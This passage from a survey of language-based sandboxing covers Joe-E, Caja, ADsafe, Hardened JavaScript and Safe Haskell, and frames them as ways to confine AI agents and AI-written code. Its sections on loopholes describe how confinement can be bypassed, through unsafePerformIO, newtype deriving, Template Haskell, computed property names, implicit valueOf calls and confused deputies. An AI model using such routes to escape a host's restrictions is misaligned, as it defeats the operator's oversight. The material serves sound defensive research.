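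The standard library is the largest source of ambient authority. Java's `File` constructor gives code access to any file it can name, so Joe-E removes it. Joe-E also removes `getParentFile`, because code holding one file could use it to climb to the root directory and reach everything on the disk. A second `File` constructor opens a named file within a given directory, which fits the capability model, except that Java treats the name as an absolute path if the directory argument is null. Joe-E replaces this constructor with a wrapper that checks for the directory at run time. Sorting a library into safe and unsafe parts in this way is called taming.

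Taming is the part of Joe-E most likely to fail, because a person has to judge whether each method is safe to allow. A security review of a browser written in E found several methods that E's designers had allowed by mistake. Mettler and colleagues call the difficulty of taming "a substantial weakness" in their approach and accept that they may have made similar errors. Every tamed method belongs to the trusted base, along with the verifier, the compiler and the Java runtime. Joe-E also doesn't limit computing time or memory, so untrusted code can still hang the program.

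The paper's largest test of Joe-E was Waterken, a server that runs web applications whose owners do not trust one another. It has about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 lines of unrestricted Java. The unrestricted part needs the same careful review as any other Java program, so the benefit of Joe-E is that less code needs that review.

### Verifying purity from a method's signature

A Joe-E method can use only its arguments, its own object, the objects it creates and a global scope that offers no capabilities. Its signature, the line that declares the types of its arguments and result, therefore limits what it can do. If the object and all the arguments have immutable types, the method cannot change anything that existed before the call. Joe-E methods also have no access to clocks or other sources of varying results, so the same arguments always give the same result. A method with both properties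 is functionally pure, and a reviewer can recognise it without reading its body. Mettler, Wagner and colleagues used this approach to port an HTML parser of over 10,000 lines to Joe-E as a pure function.

Mettler and colleagues apply similar reasoning to an image viewer that accepts plug-ins for new file formats. Each plug-in must be an immutable object with one method, which takes an array of bytes and returns a bitmap. A malicious plug-in can return the wrong picture, but it can't send data over the network or keep data from one image to use when decoding the next. The method is not quite pure, because Java's arrays are mutable and the plug-in could overwrite the bytes it receives. Joe-E's library supplies an immutable array type that would prevent this.

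### Caja's mixture of static and inserted checks

JavaScript gives a checker much less information, because it has no declared types and the expression `o[e]` reads whichever property `e` names when the program runs. Caja, a Google project for placing untrusted code in web pages, therefore checked code partly before it ran and partly while it ran.

Before untrusted code runs, Caja wraps each piece, called a module, in a function. Any variable the module uses but does not define becomes a parameter of this function, so the host page decides what it refers to. Caja rejects modules that try to assign to these variables. It also excludes constructs such as `with`, which makes it unclear what a name refers to, and `this`, which can give access to the object that holds all global variables.

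Caja checks property access at run time by replacing each read with a call to `getPub` and each write with a call to `setPub`. These functions receive the actual object and property name, and they reject any name that is not on a list of harmless ones. A module can also freeze an object so that `setPub` rejects all changes to it, which lets other modules share it safely.

The program that runs therefore differs from the one the programmer wrote, and the trusted base has to include the rewriting step and both inserted functions. Existing code is also hard to move into Caja's core language, Cajita, because Cajita differs too much from ordinary JavaScript. Caja offered a more familiar language, Valija, which it translated into Cajita, but the translated code ran much more slowly.

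### Proving that two programs cannot interfere

Miller's rules describe how references should spread, but whether a particular language obeys them must be proved separately. In *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications*, Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly (2010) proved this for two subsets of JavaScript. They had found that two systems then in use, ADsafe and Facebook's JavaScript subset, failed to isolate untrusted applications. They wanted a theorem for web pages that run several untrusted components one after another.

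Their proof models memory as a heap H, a collection of locations that a program can read or write. An action is a read or a write at one location. One set of actions can influence another if the first includes a write to a location that the second reads. For a program t that starts with heap H, auth(H, t) is an upper bound on the actions t can perform on the locations in H.

Suppose t runs to completion and changes the heap from H to K, and let u be any other program. Let New stand for all actions on locations that t created. A language is *authority safe* if its bound is valid and two conditions hold:

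- *Only connectivity begets connectivity*: if nothing t did can influence auth(H, u), then auth(K, u) = auth(H, u).
- *No authority amplification*: if something t did can influence it, then auth(K, u) ⊆ auth(H, u) ∪ auth(H, t) ∪ New.

To change u's authority, t must write somewhere that u may read, and it can pass on only authority that it already had or has just created.

*Capability safety* also explains where authority comes from. Each capability designates one location and carries the right to read it, write it or both. A program's text determines which capabilities the program holds. A capability's authority covers its location and, if the capability permits reading, may include the authority of any capabilities stored there. A program's authority is the union of the authorities of its capabilities. The language is capability safe if this union is a valid bound and the authority of every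 capability obeys the two conditions.

Capability safety implies authority safety because auth(H, u) is the union of the authorities of the capabilities that u holds. The set of capabilities does not change, since it depends only on u's text. If t cannot influence anything in auth(H, u), it cannot influence the authority of any of these capabilities, so their union stays the same. If t can influence some of them, each authority grows by at most auth(H, t) and New, so the union also grows by at most that much.

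Isolation follows from authority safety. Let Alice's program run first and change the heap from H₁ to H₂, and let Bob's run second. The difficulty, as Taly explains in slides for a talk on the paper, is that Bob's authority depends on H₂, which nobody knows before Alice's program has run. The proof gets round this in four steps:

1. Before either program runs, the host checks that auth(H₁, Alice) cannot influence auth(H₁, Bob).
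2. Everything that Alice's program does falls within auth(H₁, Alice) or concerns locations that it creates itself, so it cannot influence auth(H₁, Bob).
3. By the connectivity condition, auth(H₂, Bob) = auth(H₁, Bob).
4. Everything that Bob's program does falls within that set or concerns new locations of its own, so nothing Alice's program wrote can affect it.

The same argument extends to any number of components. If the host also checks that no component starts with authority over a forbidden resource, none of them will ever access one. All the checks use the initial heap, so the host can finish them before it runs any untrusted code.

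Maffeis and colleagues proved capability safety for a simplified core of Cajita. They also proved authority safety for Js, a more permissive subset that is not based on capabilities. Js allows `this` and global variables, but it rewrites risky expressions, makes built-in objects read-only and adds a different prefix to each component's variables. The resources a Js program can reach depend so heavily on the heap that the researchers saw no useful way to assign the program a fixed set of capabilities. Authority safety is therefore more general than capability safety, and it is sufficient for isolation.

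The theorems cover only the 1999 version of JavaScript and components that run in sequence and do not need to communicate. The Cajita result applies to the design, but not to Google's code or the translation from Valija. It assumes that `getPub` and `setPub` behave as specified, and in particular that `getPub` never returns the built-in functions that run text as code.

### Capability safety does not supply the policy

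Dimoulas, Moore and colleagues raise the main objection in *Declarative Policies for Capability Control* (2014), which is that a program can obey every rule of a capability-safe language and still violate its owner's policy. Their example is a web page for people who write scientific papers, with a to-do list, a manager for conference deadlines and an advertising service that the deadline manager displays. The to-do list and the deadline manager need to save data in the browser's local storage. The page gives each a wrapper that adds a fixed prefix to every key, so that neither can read or change the other's entries.

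The page's owner wants to be sure that neither component ever gets unrestricted access to the storage. Capability safety guarantees only that they cannot get it unless some object gives it to them. The owner still has to trust the wrapper, and any other code that holds the storage and deals with these components, not to give them that access. The owner also wants the advertising service to have no effect on what the page stores, since it could use stored data to track the reader. The service never holds a reference to the storage, but it exchanges messages with the deadline manager, which does write there, and these messages may affect what the manager writes.

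The objection is correct, and the usual reply is that programmers express the policy in wrappers. Capability safety makes this practical because other code cannot bypass a wrapper, so a reviewer can check the policy by reading the wrapper alone. Mettler and colleagues illustrate this with a currency for an online game. Players hold purses, and a purse accepts a transfer only if both purses use the same currency and the amount is neither negative nor more than the sender has. Only code with a reference to the currency object can create money. To confirm that players cannot create money by trading, a reviewer needs to read only two short classes.

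Wrappers can also withdraw access. Miller uses the caretaker, a pattern David Redell published in 1974, to answer researchers who had argued that capability systems cannot do this because a reference lasts forever once given. The operator of the invoice agent could create an object that forwards every message to Writer, and a switch that stops the forwarding. The operator gives Agent the forwarder and keeps the switch. Turning off the switch ends Agent's access. This change is not visible from permissions alone, because Agent never had permission to use Writer and still has permission to use the forwarder. The caretaker fails if the object behind it gives out direct references to itself. A membrane handles that case by wrapping every capability that passes through it in either direction.

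Dimoulas and colleagues propose separating the policy from the code. In their system, a programmer attaches to a capability a list of the components that may use it. Contracts, which are run-time checks at the boundaries between components, stop any other component from using it and identify the one that tried. Existing components need no changes. The programmer can also list the components that may *influence* how the capability is used, even indirectly. Contracts cannot enforce this second list, because a component entitled to use the capability may have been influenced by one that is not on the list. A type system enforces it instead, by recording which components have affected each value. It rejects the page if an answer from the advertising service affects whether the deadline manager writes to storage.

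The type system requires many annotations, so the researchers prove that programmers can adopt it one component at a time without weakening the guarantees for components that already use it. The proofs are for a small model language, though contracts and types of both kinds already exist for full languages.

In the invoice example, a list of the second kind would have revealed the problem with Notifier, because Agent influences what Mailer sends even though Agent never uses Mailer.

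### Where these ideas are in use

Google retired Caja in 2021, but its approach continues in Hardened JavaScript, which Miller helped design. A program first calls `lockdown`, which freezes the built-in objects that all JavaScript code shares. Maffeis and colleagues had shown that Facebook applications could exchange messages through those objects. The program can then run untrusted code in a `Compartment`, which has its own global object containing harmless built-ins and whatever the host adds. The `harden` function freezes an object and everything reachable through its properties, so that compartments can share it.

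Hardened JavaScript needs much less rewriting than Caja did because JavaScript itself has changed. In strict mode, added in 2009, an ordinary function call no longer provides the global object as `this`. Some restrictions on the source text remain. The standard implementation uses a simple, conservative check to reject code that seems to contain an `import` expression, even when the word appears only in a comment.

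The cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask uses Hardened JavaScript to run extensions by outside developers, and the Agoric blockchain uses it for smart contracts. LavaMoat applies the same compartments to an application's third-party packages. Outside JavaScript, the WebAssembly System Interface gives a program access only to the directories its host has opened for it. Among 2026 agent systems, Zhou and colleagues' `RIO` treats file paths as capabilities, and other designs record in a program's types which capabilities it uses.

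In all these systems, the host still has to choose what to pass to the restricted code. If it gives a compartment the browser's standard `fetch` function, the code inside can contact any server that the page can. To allow only one server, the host has to write a narrower function and pass that instead.

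## Safe Haskell and the difference between type safety and security

Object-capability languages limit a program by limiting the references it receives. In Haskell, an operator can instead require the program to have a certain type, as with the `ReportIO` type for the invoice agent. This works only if types describe behaviour accurately, and in ordinary Haskell a hostile author can write code that does things its type rules out. Safe Haskell is meant to prevent this by combining a safe subset of the language with a system for trusting libraries.

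### Pure functions and IO actions

As in Joe-E, a pure function has no side effects and always gives the same result for the same arguments. In Haskell, a function of type `String -> Int`, which takes text and returns an integer, should be pure. It can count the words in text it receives, but it cannot open a file to get that text.

For everything else, Haskell has the type `IO`. The standard function `readFile` has the type `FilePath -> IO String`. It takes a path and returns an action that, when run, reads the file and produces its text. A program can join several actions into a longer one, which also has an `IO` type. Standard functions do not normally let a program run an action and return the result as a plain value, so a pure function cannot run an action internally.

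### How a hostile author gets round the types

GHC, the main Haskell compiler, provides a function called `unsafePerformIO`, of type `IO a -> a`, which lets code perform I/O inside a function whose type says it is pure. *Safe Haskell* (Terei, Mazières and colleagues, 2012) uses it to define a function `f` that has a pure type but adds the current time in microseconds to its argument. Computing `f 3` once and adding the result to itself always gives an even number, but `f 3 + f 3` may give an odd one, because the clock can advance between the two calls. If `f` were pure, the two programs would be equivalent. A hostile author could also use `unsafePerformIO` to delete files while computing an integer.

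The foreign function interface, which lets Haskell call C functions, creates a similar problem. The programmer declares the type of each C function, and the compiler cannot check the declaration. A programmer can correctly declare the sine function as pure, but could also declare a function that deletes files as pure.

Other loopholes are harder to spot. An extension called Generalised Newtype Deriving copies the operations of an existing type to a new type that wraps it. Terei and colleagues tested it on a list type whose module accepts only elements above a fixed minimum, and produced a list with a minimum of 1 that contained −5 and 0. The extension treated a type and its wrapper as interchangeable everywhere because they are stored identically in memory. Here the wrapper ranked numbers in reverse, so elements valid under one order were invalid under the other.

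GHC has unsafe features for good reasons. The widely used `ByteString` library, for example, reads memory directly for speed, but the functions it offers to other code behave as pure functions. Banning unsafe features entirely would exclude this library and everything built on it. Terei and colleagues therefore needed both rules for the safe subset and a way to trust some code outside it.

### The five guarantees

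Code in the safe subset has five guarantees, provided the trusted base is correct:

- *Type safety*: the program never treats a value of one type as a value of another.
- *Referential transparency*: functions are deterministic and evaluating them has no side effects, though they may run for ever or raise an exception.
- *Module encapsulation*: other code can use only what a module exports, and can create and examine the module's abstract values only through exported functions.
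- *Modular reasoning*: adding an import does not change the meaning of existing code that doesn't depend on the imported module.
- *Semantic consistency*: an expression that compiles in both the safe subset and full Haskell means the same in both.

The 2012 design forbids some features and restricts others:

| Feature | What it does | Rule in the safe subset | Guarantee it could break |
|---|---|---|---|
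| `unsafePerformIO` and similar functions | run an IO action inside a pure function | forbidden | referential transparency, type safety |
| Template Haskell | generates code during compilation and can use names that a module does not export | forbidden | module encapsulation |
| Generalised Newtype Deriving | copies operations from a type to its wrapper | forbidden | type safety, module encapsulation |
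| Rewrite rules | tell the compiler to replace some expressions with others | forbidden | modular reasoning |
| Foreign function interface | calls code in other languages | every imported function must have an IO type | referential transparency |
| `Typeable` | describes types at run time, so that programs can convert values | only the compiler may write the descriptions | type safety, module encapsulation |
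| Overlapping instances | let a specific definition replace a general one | both definitions must be in the same module | modular reasoning |

None of these rules changes what an accepted program does, which is how the design preserves semantic consistency.

### Why a safe program may delete every file

Terei and colleagues point out that a program in the safe subset can still delete all the user's files. Edward Yang's *Unintuitive facts about Safe Haskell* (2012) gives a one-line example, an IO action that runs a shell command to erase the disk. Safe Haskell accepts it because its type is accurate, since an IO action may have any effect.

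Safe Haskell guarantees that a program has no effects beyond those its type allows. Whether those effects are acceptable is a matter of policy and differs between applications. A program that clears out old backups has to delete files, while a calculator never should. Terei and colleagues deliberately left such decisions to the people who build on Safe Haskell.

An operator therefore needs to check both that a program stays within the safe subset and that it has the permitted type. For the calculator agent, whose programs must have the type `Int`, the safe-subset check alone would accept a program of type `IO ()` that deletes files. The type check alone would accept a program that deletes files through `unsafePerformIO` and then returns a number.

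In the forum thread *Safety of LLM generated code*, Haskell programmers disagreed over how useful such checks are for AI-written code. One argued that if a codebase should contain no IO, it is fairly straightforward to check that it doesn't. Another said that neither Safe Haskell nor any effect system would persuade them to rely on code that nobody understands. These positions are compatible, because types can show that a generated parser never accesses a file but not that it parses correctly.

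### From type safety to a file policy

Most useful agents need some effects, so the operator has to define a type that allows only those. Terei and colleagues show how to do this for plug-ins by untrusted authors, with a restricted version of IO called `RIO`. (Zhou and colleagues later used the same name for their own type.) A simplified version of the module starts like this:

```haskell
module RIO (RIO, runRIO, rioReadFile, rioWriteFile) where

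newtype RIO a = UnsafeRIO (IO a)

runRIO :: RIO a -> IO a
runRIO (UnsafeRIO action) = action
```

The second statement defines `RIO` as a wrapper around an ordinary IO action. Its constructor, `UnsafeRIO`, is the only way to put an action into the wrapper. The first line lists the module's exports, which do not include `UnsafeRIO`. Code outside the module can therefore refer to the type `RIO` but cannot turn its own IO actions into `RIO` actions.

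The module exports two operations that produce `RIO` actions from scratch:

- `rioReadFile`, which takes a path and returns the file's text.
- `rioWriteFile`, which takes a path and some text and writes the text to the file.

Both first pass the path to `pathOK`, a function the operator writes, and go ahead if it returns true. The module also defines how to join `RIO` actions into longer ones.

The operator requires each plug-in to supply one action of type `RIO ()`, where the brackets mean that it returns no value. The plug-in's author can build this action only from the two file operations and pure code. The main program then uses `runRIO` to unwrap the action and run it. The plug-in can use `runRIO` too without doing harm, because the result is an ordinary IO action that it cannot put back into `RIO`.

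Before a plug-in runs, the compiler checks that it stays within the safe subset, that it imports only trusted modules, and that its action has the type `RIO ()`. These checks rely on each of Safe Haskell's guarantees to ensure that every file access goes through `pathOK`. Without module encapsulation, for example, a plug-in could use Template Haskell to reach `RIO`'s hidden constructor.

An ordinary run-time test decides whether the plug-in may access each file. The compiler does not check which paths the plug-in will request, or whether `pathOK` is sensible. If the operator wrote a `pathOK` that always returned true, the program would still compile and Safe Haskell's guarantees would still hold, but the plug-in could read and write any file that the main program can.

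The example would need changes to suit the invoice agent. It uses the same test for reading and writing, so an agent allowed to read the invoices could also overwrite them. The operator would need a separate test for each operation. `rioReadFile` also returns empty text instead of an error when a path fails the `pathOK` test, so an agent could mistake a forbidden file for a blank invoice.

The simplest policy of this kind allows no IO. Terei and colleagues used it for GHCi Online, a website that runs Haskell code from anonymous visitors, and defined the type that enforces it in six lines of code. Two older services, LambdaBot and TryHaskell, filtered the text of programs and relied on a list of permitted modules. In a forum thread on the future of Safe Haskell, TryHaskell's author described its defences as layers of friction that make abuse hard but not impossible. These defences include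 a new process for each evaluation and tight limits on time and memory.

### Labels and trust

Safe Haskell gives every module (a unit of code with its own export list) one of three labels:

- *Safe*: the compiler has checked that the module stays within the safe subset.
- *Trustworthy*: the module may use unsafe features internally, but its author vouches that other code cannot misuse what it exports.
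- *Unsafe*: the module has neither assurance, and Safe modules cannot import it.

If the author gives no label, the compiler infers either Safe or Unsafe. It never infers Trustworthy, because that label is a person's claim about code the compiler cannot check.

Trust depends on who is compiling the code. Haskell programmers distribute modules in packages, and a user U trusts a module M in one of two cases:

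1. M is Safe, and U trusts every module that M imports directly.
2. M is Trustworthy, U trusts the package that contains M, and U trusts every import that M's author marked with the keyword `safe`.

The compiler applies the same rule to each of those imports. In an example by Terei and colleagues, U trusts a package P, which contains a Trustworthy module M. M imports an unsafe module in the ordinary way, so P's author takes responsibility for how M uses it. M also imports the module Buggle from someone else's package, Wuggle, and marks this import `safe`. P's author takes no responsibility for Buggle, so the compiler checks it. Buggle is labelled Safe and imports only Haskell's standard Prelude, which U also trusts. U can therefore trust M without trusting Wuggle's author.

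The first release of Safe Haskell always checked whether the user trusted a package, but library authors found that code that compiled on their own machines failed on other people's. The compiler now makes this check only when the `-fpackage-trust` flag is set. Without the flag, any author can label a module Trustworthy and the compiler will accept the label. Yang advises anyone who runs untrusted code to always use the flag.

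Library authors sometimes have to label a module Unsafe even though it would pass the compiler's check. Suppose the `RIO` library has a separate module containing a helper, meant for internal use, that turns any IO action into an `RIO` action. The helper's type is accurate and it follows the rules of the safe subset, so the compiler infers that the module is Safe. A plug-in could then import the helper and bypass `pathOK`. The compiler cannot detect that the helper defeats the policy, so the author has to mark the module Unsafe by hand.

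### How much existing code qualified

Terei and colleagues first labelled `base`, the package that contains Haskell's standard library. They had to declare 59 (66%) of its 90 modules Trustworthy, and the compiler inferred that 23 were Safe. They split five others into safe and unsafe parts, and the remaining three were Unsafe. The high share of Trustworthy modules is unsurprising in a library that deals directly with memory and the operating system, but it means that a guarantee about an agent's code depends on people's judgement of much of the standard library. Joe-E's guarantee similarly depends on its designers' judgement of Java's standard library.

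In a test on packages from Hackage, the main public collection of Haskell code, the compiler inferred that 3,985 of 14,645 modules (27%) were Safe. Another test kept the restrictions on language features but let packages import anything, and 1,278 of 1,546 packages (83%) compiled. Generalised Newtype Deriving was a cause in about half of the failures, and Template Haskell in about a third.

One test counted modules and the other counted packages, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. The large gap still suggests that most modules failed because of what they imported, not because of their own code. The researchers expected the 27% to rise as library authors separated safe functions from unsafe ones and added labels.

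Inferred labels can also change without warning. According to a GHC issue, *reexport IsList class from a trustworthy module*, the compiler used to infer that the package `data-default` was safe. It stopped doing so when another package, `dlist`, added a harmless feature available only from an unsafe module. Safe Haskell rejects an import of an unsafe module even if the program uses only harmless parts of it.

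### Exhaustion and the danger of compiling

Safe Haskell does not limit how much processor time or memory a program uses. Terei and colleagues knew of no solution except operating system limits. Yang adds that Haskell's command for stopping a thread may not work on an infinite loop that allocates no memory, so a host cannot rely on it to stop hostile code.

Compiling untrusted code is also risky, which matters to an operator who uses the compiler as a checker. GHC can run other programs during compilation. A preprocessor, which edits source code before the compiler reads it, may read private files or try to remove the Safe label. Some packages come with their own build programs, which need file access. GHC's documentation, *Safe Haskell*, advises users to compile untrusted code in a sandbox and to request the safe subset on the command line, where the source code cannot override it.

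Terei and colleagues offered "no formal guarantee" that Safe Haskell closed every loophole, because GHC is so complex. Maffeis and colleagues, by contrast, proved isolation for simplified JavaScript subsets.

### What upkeep revealed

GHC regularly gains new features, and each one could break one of Safe Haskell's guarantees. In December 2022, Hécate, a Haskell developer, described one such case in a mailing-list post, *Deprecating Safe Haskell, or heavily investing in it?*. The DerivingVia extension, which can break module encapsulation, was missing from the list of extensions forbidden in safe code until May 2021. Safe Haskell permits any language extension that isn't on this list, so its soundness depends on GHC's developers assessing every new feature correctly.

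Generalised Newtype Deriving has been type-safe since GHC 7.8, as a GHC issue titled *GeneralizedNewtypeDeriving is still not Safe* explains. Safe Haskell's safe subset still excludes it because it can break module encapsulation if a library's author forgets to declare that a type and its wrapper are not interchangeable. The extension also became popular enough for GHC to include it in the default set of extensions, so GHC's *9.2.1 notes* advise users of Safe Haskell to select an older set explicitly.

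Richard Eisenberg (2021) wrote in *Safe Haskell?*, a message to a Haskell mailing list, that it was unclear which of Safe Haskell's guarantees GHC really provided. As an example, he cited a bug that let a program convert a value to any type. The original report, *Type families + hs-boot files = unsafeCoerce*, says that the bug persists even if the main module is declared Safe. The bug arose because the compiler did not check that separately compiled modules agreed on the definition of a type.

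### The debate on removal

Eisenberg asked in April 2021 whether anyone relied on Safe Haskell. It took up hundreds or perhaps thousands of lines of delicate code in the compiler, and he expected to propose removing it unless users objected. He soon changed his mind, arguing in a later reply (2021) that programmers need some system that lets them trust only a few packages. Any successor to Safe Haskell would probably need a very similar system, he argued, so removing the ​existing one would take a lot of work for little gain.

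Hécate reopened the question in 2022, arguing that the developers should either remove Safe Haskell or invest heavily in it. The removal proposal would have kept restricted IO under another name and dropped strict type safety. Chris Smith, a former user, replied that restricted IO cannot work without strict type safety, because a plug-in could use the loopholes to escape the restriction. The `RIO` example supports him. Smith still thought the drawbacks of Safe Haskell outweighed its benefits, given how few people used it.

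Viktor Dukhovni objected to Safe Haskell's approach of running untrusted code in the same memory as its host program, arguing that compile-time checks alone are too fragile. He pointed to the long series of escapes from Java's sandbox for code on web pages, and preferred to isolate untrusted code with the operating system. He also thought safety depended on correct labels across an unmanageable number of modules. Smith answered that a label in the source code cannot compromise safety because users decide separately which packages to trust, but this is true only with `-fpackage-trust` switched on.

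Dukhovni's concern about shared memory is harder to answer. A single compiler bug like the one Eisenberg cited could give a hostile program access to everything the host process can reach, and isolation by the operating system would limit the damage. However, a process-wide sandbox does not distinguish between parts of the same program, whereas `RIO` does when it lets the host use the network but prevents the plug-in from using it. An operator who runs hostile code therefore has good reason to use both `RIO` and operating-system isolation.

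Others wanted to keep Safe Haskell as an aid to auditing. Iavor Diatchki suggested moving the labels out of the source code into a separate file, so each user could decide which modules to trust. On the forum, one programmer valued it as a defence against malicious code in third-party libraries. A co-author of the 2012 paper called it a good idea that had never attracted enough enthusiasts, and thought it would be "plausible to lay it to rest".

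GHC still includes Safe Haskell, and maintenance continues. The current documentation does not mark it as deprecated, and the list of restrictions now includes DerivingVia. The documentation lists four guarantees instead of five, because it no longer lists type safety separately. In 2025 the committee that oversees changes to the language accepted a proposal, *Categorization of Language Extensions*, that classed many extensions as stable or deprecated but postponed a decision on Safe, Trustworthy and Unsafe. In May 2026 Wolfgang Jeltsch, in *Turn `Trustworthy` into `Safe` in `base` where possible*, relabelled five standard library modules from Trustworthy to Safe, so the compiler now checks code that users previously had to trust.

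Safe Haskell may also gain new users through work on agents. Zhou and colleagues identify it as the way to close the loopholes in ELBA, their Haskell system for agents.

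## Indirect invocation in JavaScript sandboxes and command rules

Safe Haskell's `RIO` type confines a plug-in only if the plug-in has no other route to the file system. Checkers often fail to close such routes because they block an operation's name but leave another way to perform it. *Indirect invocation* means performing a forbidden operation without naming it. JavaScript and the command shell that coding agents use both allow it in many ways.

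### How a program can avoid the name

A check on a program's text assumes that the text reveals what the program will do. Each form of indirect invocation breaks a different part of that assumption:

| Form | What happens | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Computed name | the program works out a name while it runs | a program must contain the name of anything it uses |
| Implicit call | the language calls a method by itself, for example to turn an object into text | every call appears in the text |
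| Callback | other software calls a function that the program supplied, and chooses the arguments | the program holds only the references its operator gave it |
| Shared built-in object | outside code changes an object that all programs use | an approved name always means the same thing |
| New code | the program passes text to an interpreter | the checked text is all the code that runs |
| Confused deputy | a more privileged program performs the operation on request | a program can cause only what it has permission to do |

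Implicit calls can defeat even a runtime check. Politz, Guha and Krishnamurthi (2014), in *Typed-Based Verification of Web Sandboxes*, give the example of a function that tries to avoid dividing by zero by first comparing the divisor with zero. If the divisor is an object, JavaScript calls its `valueOf` method to get a number, once for the comparison and again for the division. The method can return a different number each time, so the divisor can pass the check and still be zero in the division. The function becomes safe if it first confirms that both arguments are numbers, because JavaScript then has no method to call.

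Callbacks can give untrusted code a reference that nobody meant it to have. When a user clicks an element on a web page, the browser calls the function registered for clicks and passes it a description of the event, which includes a direct reference to the clicked element. In the function's source code, this description appears only as an ordinary parameter.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells the "nearly true story" of how a compiler destroyed billing information at Tymshare, a company that sold computing time on shared machines in the 1970s.

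The compiler was in a system directory. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. Its developers also wanted it to record which language features people used, in a statistics file in the same directory, so they gave it a licence to write to files there. The directory also contained the billing file. One user, who had no right to write to the billing file, named it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had a licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

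Hardy considers whether the compiler could have prevented this by checking the file name. It could have refused names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused names in the system directory, but its name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have had a right to write there. It could have refused the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

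No test on the file name could work, because the name does not show whose authority the compiler is using. The compiler had some authority from the user and some from its licence, but no way to specify to the operating system which one to apply. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

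Under Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file and the user supplies a capability for the output file. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for that file, and so can't supply one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* later gave the first formal definition of when a program is free from such attacks, and related it to information-flow integrity, which concerns what data may influence an action.

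An agent that reads email with its user's permissions is in the same position as the compiler if the sender can influence which file it opens. A rule that permits the agent to open files by name applies regardless of who chose the name. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that agents will multiply such deputies "at superhuman rates".

### ADsafe's checker and library

ADsafe, a Yahoo! system by Douglas Crockford, was meant to let web pages safely include advertisements written by strangers. A script included in a page normally has all the powers of the page's own code. In September 2009, an advertiser posing as the company Vonage bought space on the website of *The New York Times*, then changed the advertisement so that it took over the window and urged readers to download fake anti-virus software (Finifter, Weinberger and Barth, 2010, *Preventing Capability Leaks in Secure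 JavaScript Subsets*).

ADsafe has two parts. A checker called JSLint rejects any widget (an untrusted program in a page) that is not written in a safe subset of JavaScript. A library of about 1,800 lines, `adsafe.js`, performs operations on the page for the widgets that pass.

Crockford (2008), in *JSON, ADsafe, and Misty*, described ADsafe as "Static validation only, no code rewriting". This suits advertising because networks resell space to one another, and each network in the chain can run the same checker on the same text. It also avoids the slowdown from inserted checks. In Caja, which inserts such checks, Finifter and colleagues found that property reads were 21% slower in the stricter language and 1,493% slower in the more familiar one.

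JSLint rejects `eval`, which runs text as code, and every global variable except the one that leads to the ADsafe library. It also rejects `this`, which in an ordinary function call refers to `window`, the object from which code can reach everything in the page. Finally, it has a denylist of property names, and Politz and colleagues explain the reasons for each:

- `toString` and `valueOf`, because JavaScript calls these methods implicitly.
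- `caller`, `arguments` and similar names, because in some browsers they let a function inspect the code that called it.
- `prototype` and `__proto__`, because they give access to objects that determine how all text, numbers or lists behave.
- `constructor`, because it can lead to `eval`.
- Names with underscores at the ends, because the library keeps its private data under such names. JavaScript had no private fields.

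The library wraps elements of the page, such as paragraphs and images, in objects called Bunches, and a widget changes the elements by calling a Bunch's methods. The library never intentionally gives a widget a direct reference to an element, because a program can follow a few properties from any element to `window`, and from there it can reach the network, stored data and the user's location.

Syntax alone is not enough to enforce the denylist, because a widget could build a banned name from two harmless pieces of text and use it in an expression like `obj[name]`. As with sending a file, no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will ever use a banned name this way. A checker that accepted all such expressions would be unsound, but rejecting them all would also prevent a widget from looking up a word in a table.

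JSLint rejects these expressions except in a few clear cases, such as an index that must be a number. The widget's author has to write `ADSAFE.get(obj, name)` instead, which reads the property only if the actual name is not on the denylist. Other JavaScript sandboxes, including Caja and Facebook's, used very similar replacements, and some inserted them automatically. JSLint therefore establishes only that every computed access goes through the library, and whether the access is safe depends on the library's code.

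That code is hard to review. The researchers counted about 50 calls to run-time assertions, 40 tests of a value's type and 60 calls to the browser's functions for changing the page. One missing test can let a widget escape.

### Verifying the library with types

Politz, Eliopoulos and colleagues, in *ADsafety* (2011), set out to prove that the library's actual source code was safe. ADsafe's documentation did not define "safe", so they first settled a definition with Crockford. If the page does not add to the built-in prototypes (the objects from which all text, lists and so on inherit their methods), and if every widget passes JSLint, then:

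1. Widgets cannot load new code, or make ADsafe load it for them.
2. Widgets cannot affect the page outside the part assigned to them.
3. Widgets cannot obtain direct references to page elements.
4. Widgets on the same page cannot communicate with one another.

The library can be safe only if it copes with every value that a widget might pass to it. The researchers therefore defined a type, `Widget`, for all the values that can occur in code accepted by JSLint. A value of this type is either a primitive, such as a number or a piece of text, or an object that meets these conditions:

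- Its ordinary fields contain only `Widget` values.
- The program can neither read nor write its banned fields.
- It does not define its own `toString` or `valueOf`.
- If it is a function, it accepts any number of `Widget` values and returns a `Widget` value.
- It inherits only from an approved list of built-in objects and from Bunches.

The definition is recursive, so it covers objects nested to any depth. Page elements have type `HTML`, which is not part of `Widget`. A Bunch is a `Widget` value even though it contains page elements, because it stores them in a private field that widgets cannot read.

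Every library function that widgets can call has the same type:

(`Widget` ∪ `Global`) × `Widget` × … × `Widget` → `Widget`.

The first argument is `this`, which may be the global object `window`. This type assumes much less than a programmer might expect. For example, the method `append` should receive a Bunch, but JSLint lets a widget copy the method into a variable and call it with a number and some text, in which case `this` refers to `window`. The library has to test for such misuse itself.

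The type-checker takes these tests into account. JavaScript's `setTimeout` runs a function after a delay, but if it receives text, it runs the text as code. The researchers therefore gave `setTimeout` a type that accepts only functions. ADsafe offers widgets a function called `later`, which passes its argument to `setTimeout`. The argument could be any `Widget` value, including text, but `later` first tests whether it is a function. The type-checker accepts the call because of this test and would report an error without it. Similarly, the browser function that creates page elements has a type that accepts any element name except `script`, since a script element can load new code.

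The main theorem is that if the library passes the type-checker and runs first, any widget whose expressions all have the type `Widget` will still have only expressions of that type after each step of its execution. A widget can therefore never hold a page element, because page elements have the type `HTML`. It also cannot load new code, because `eval` and similar functions have no type that would let a widget or the library use them. The theorem allows a widget to crash, since a stopped widget can do no harm.

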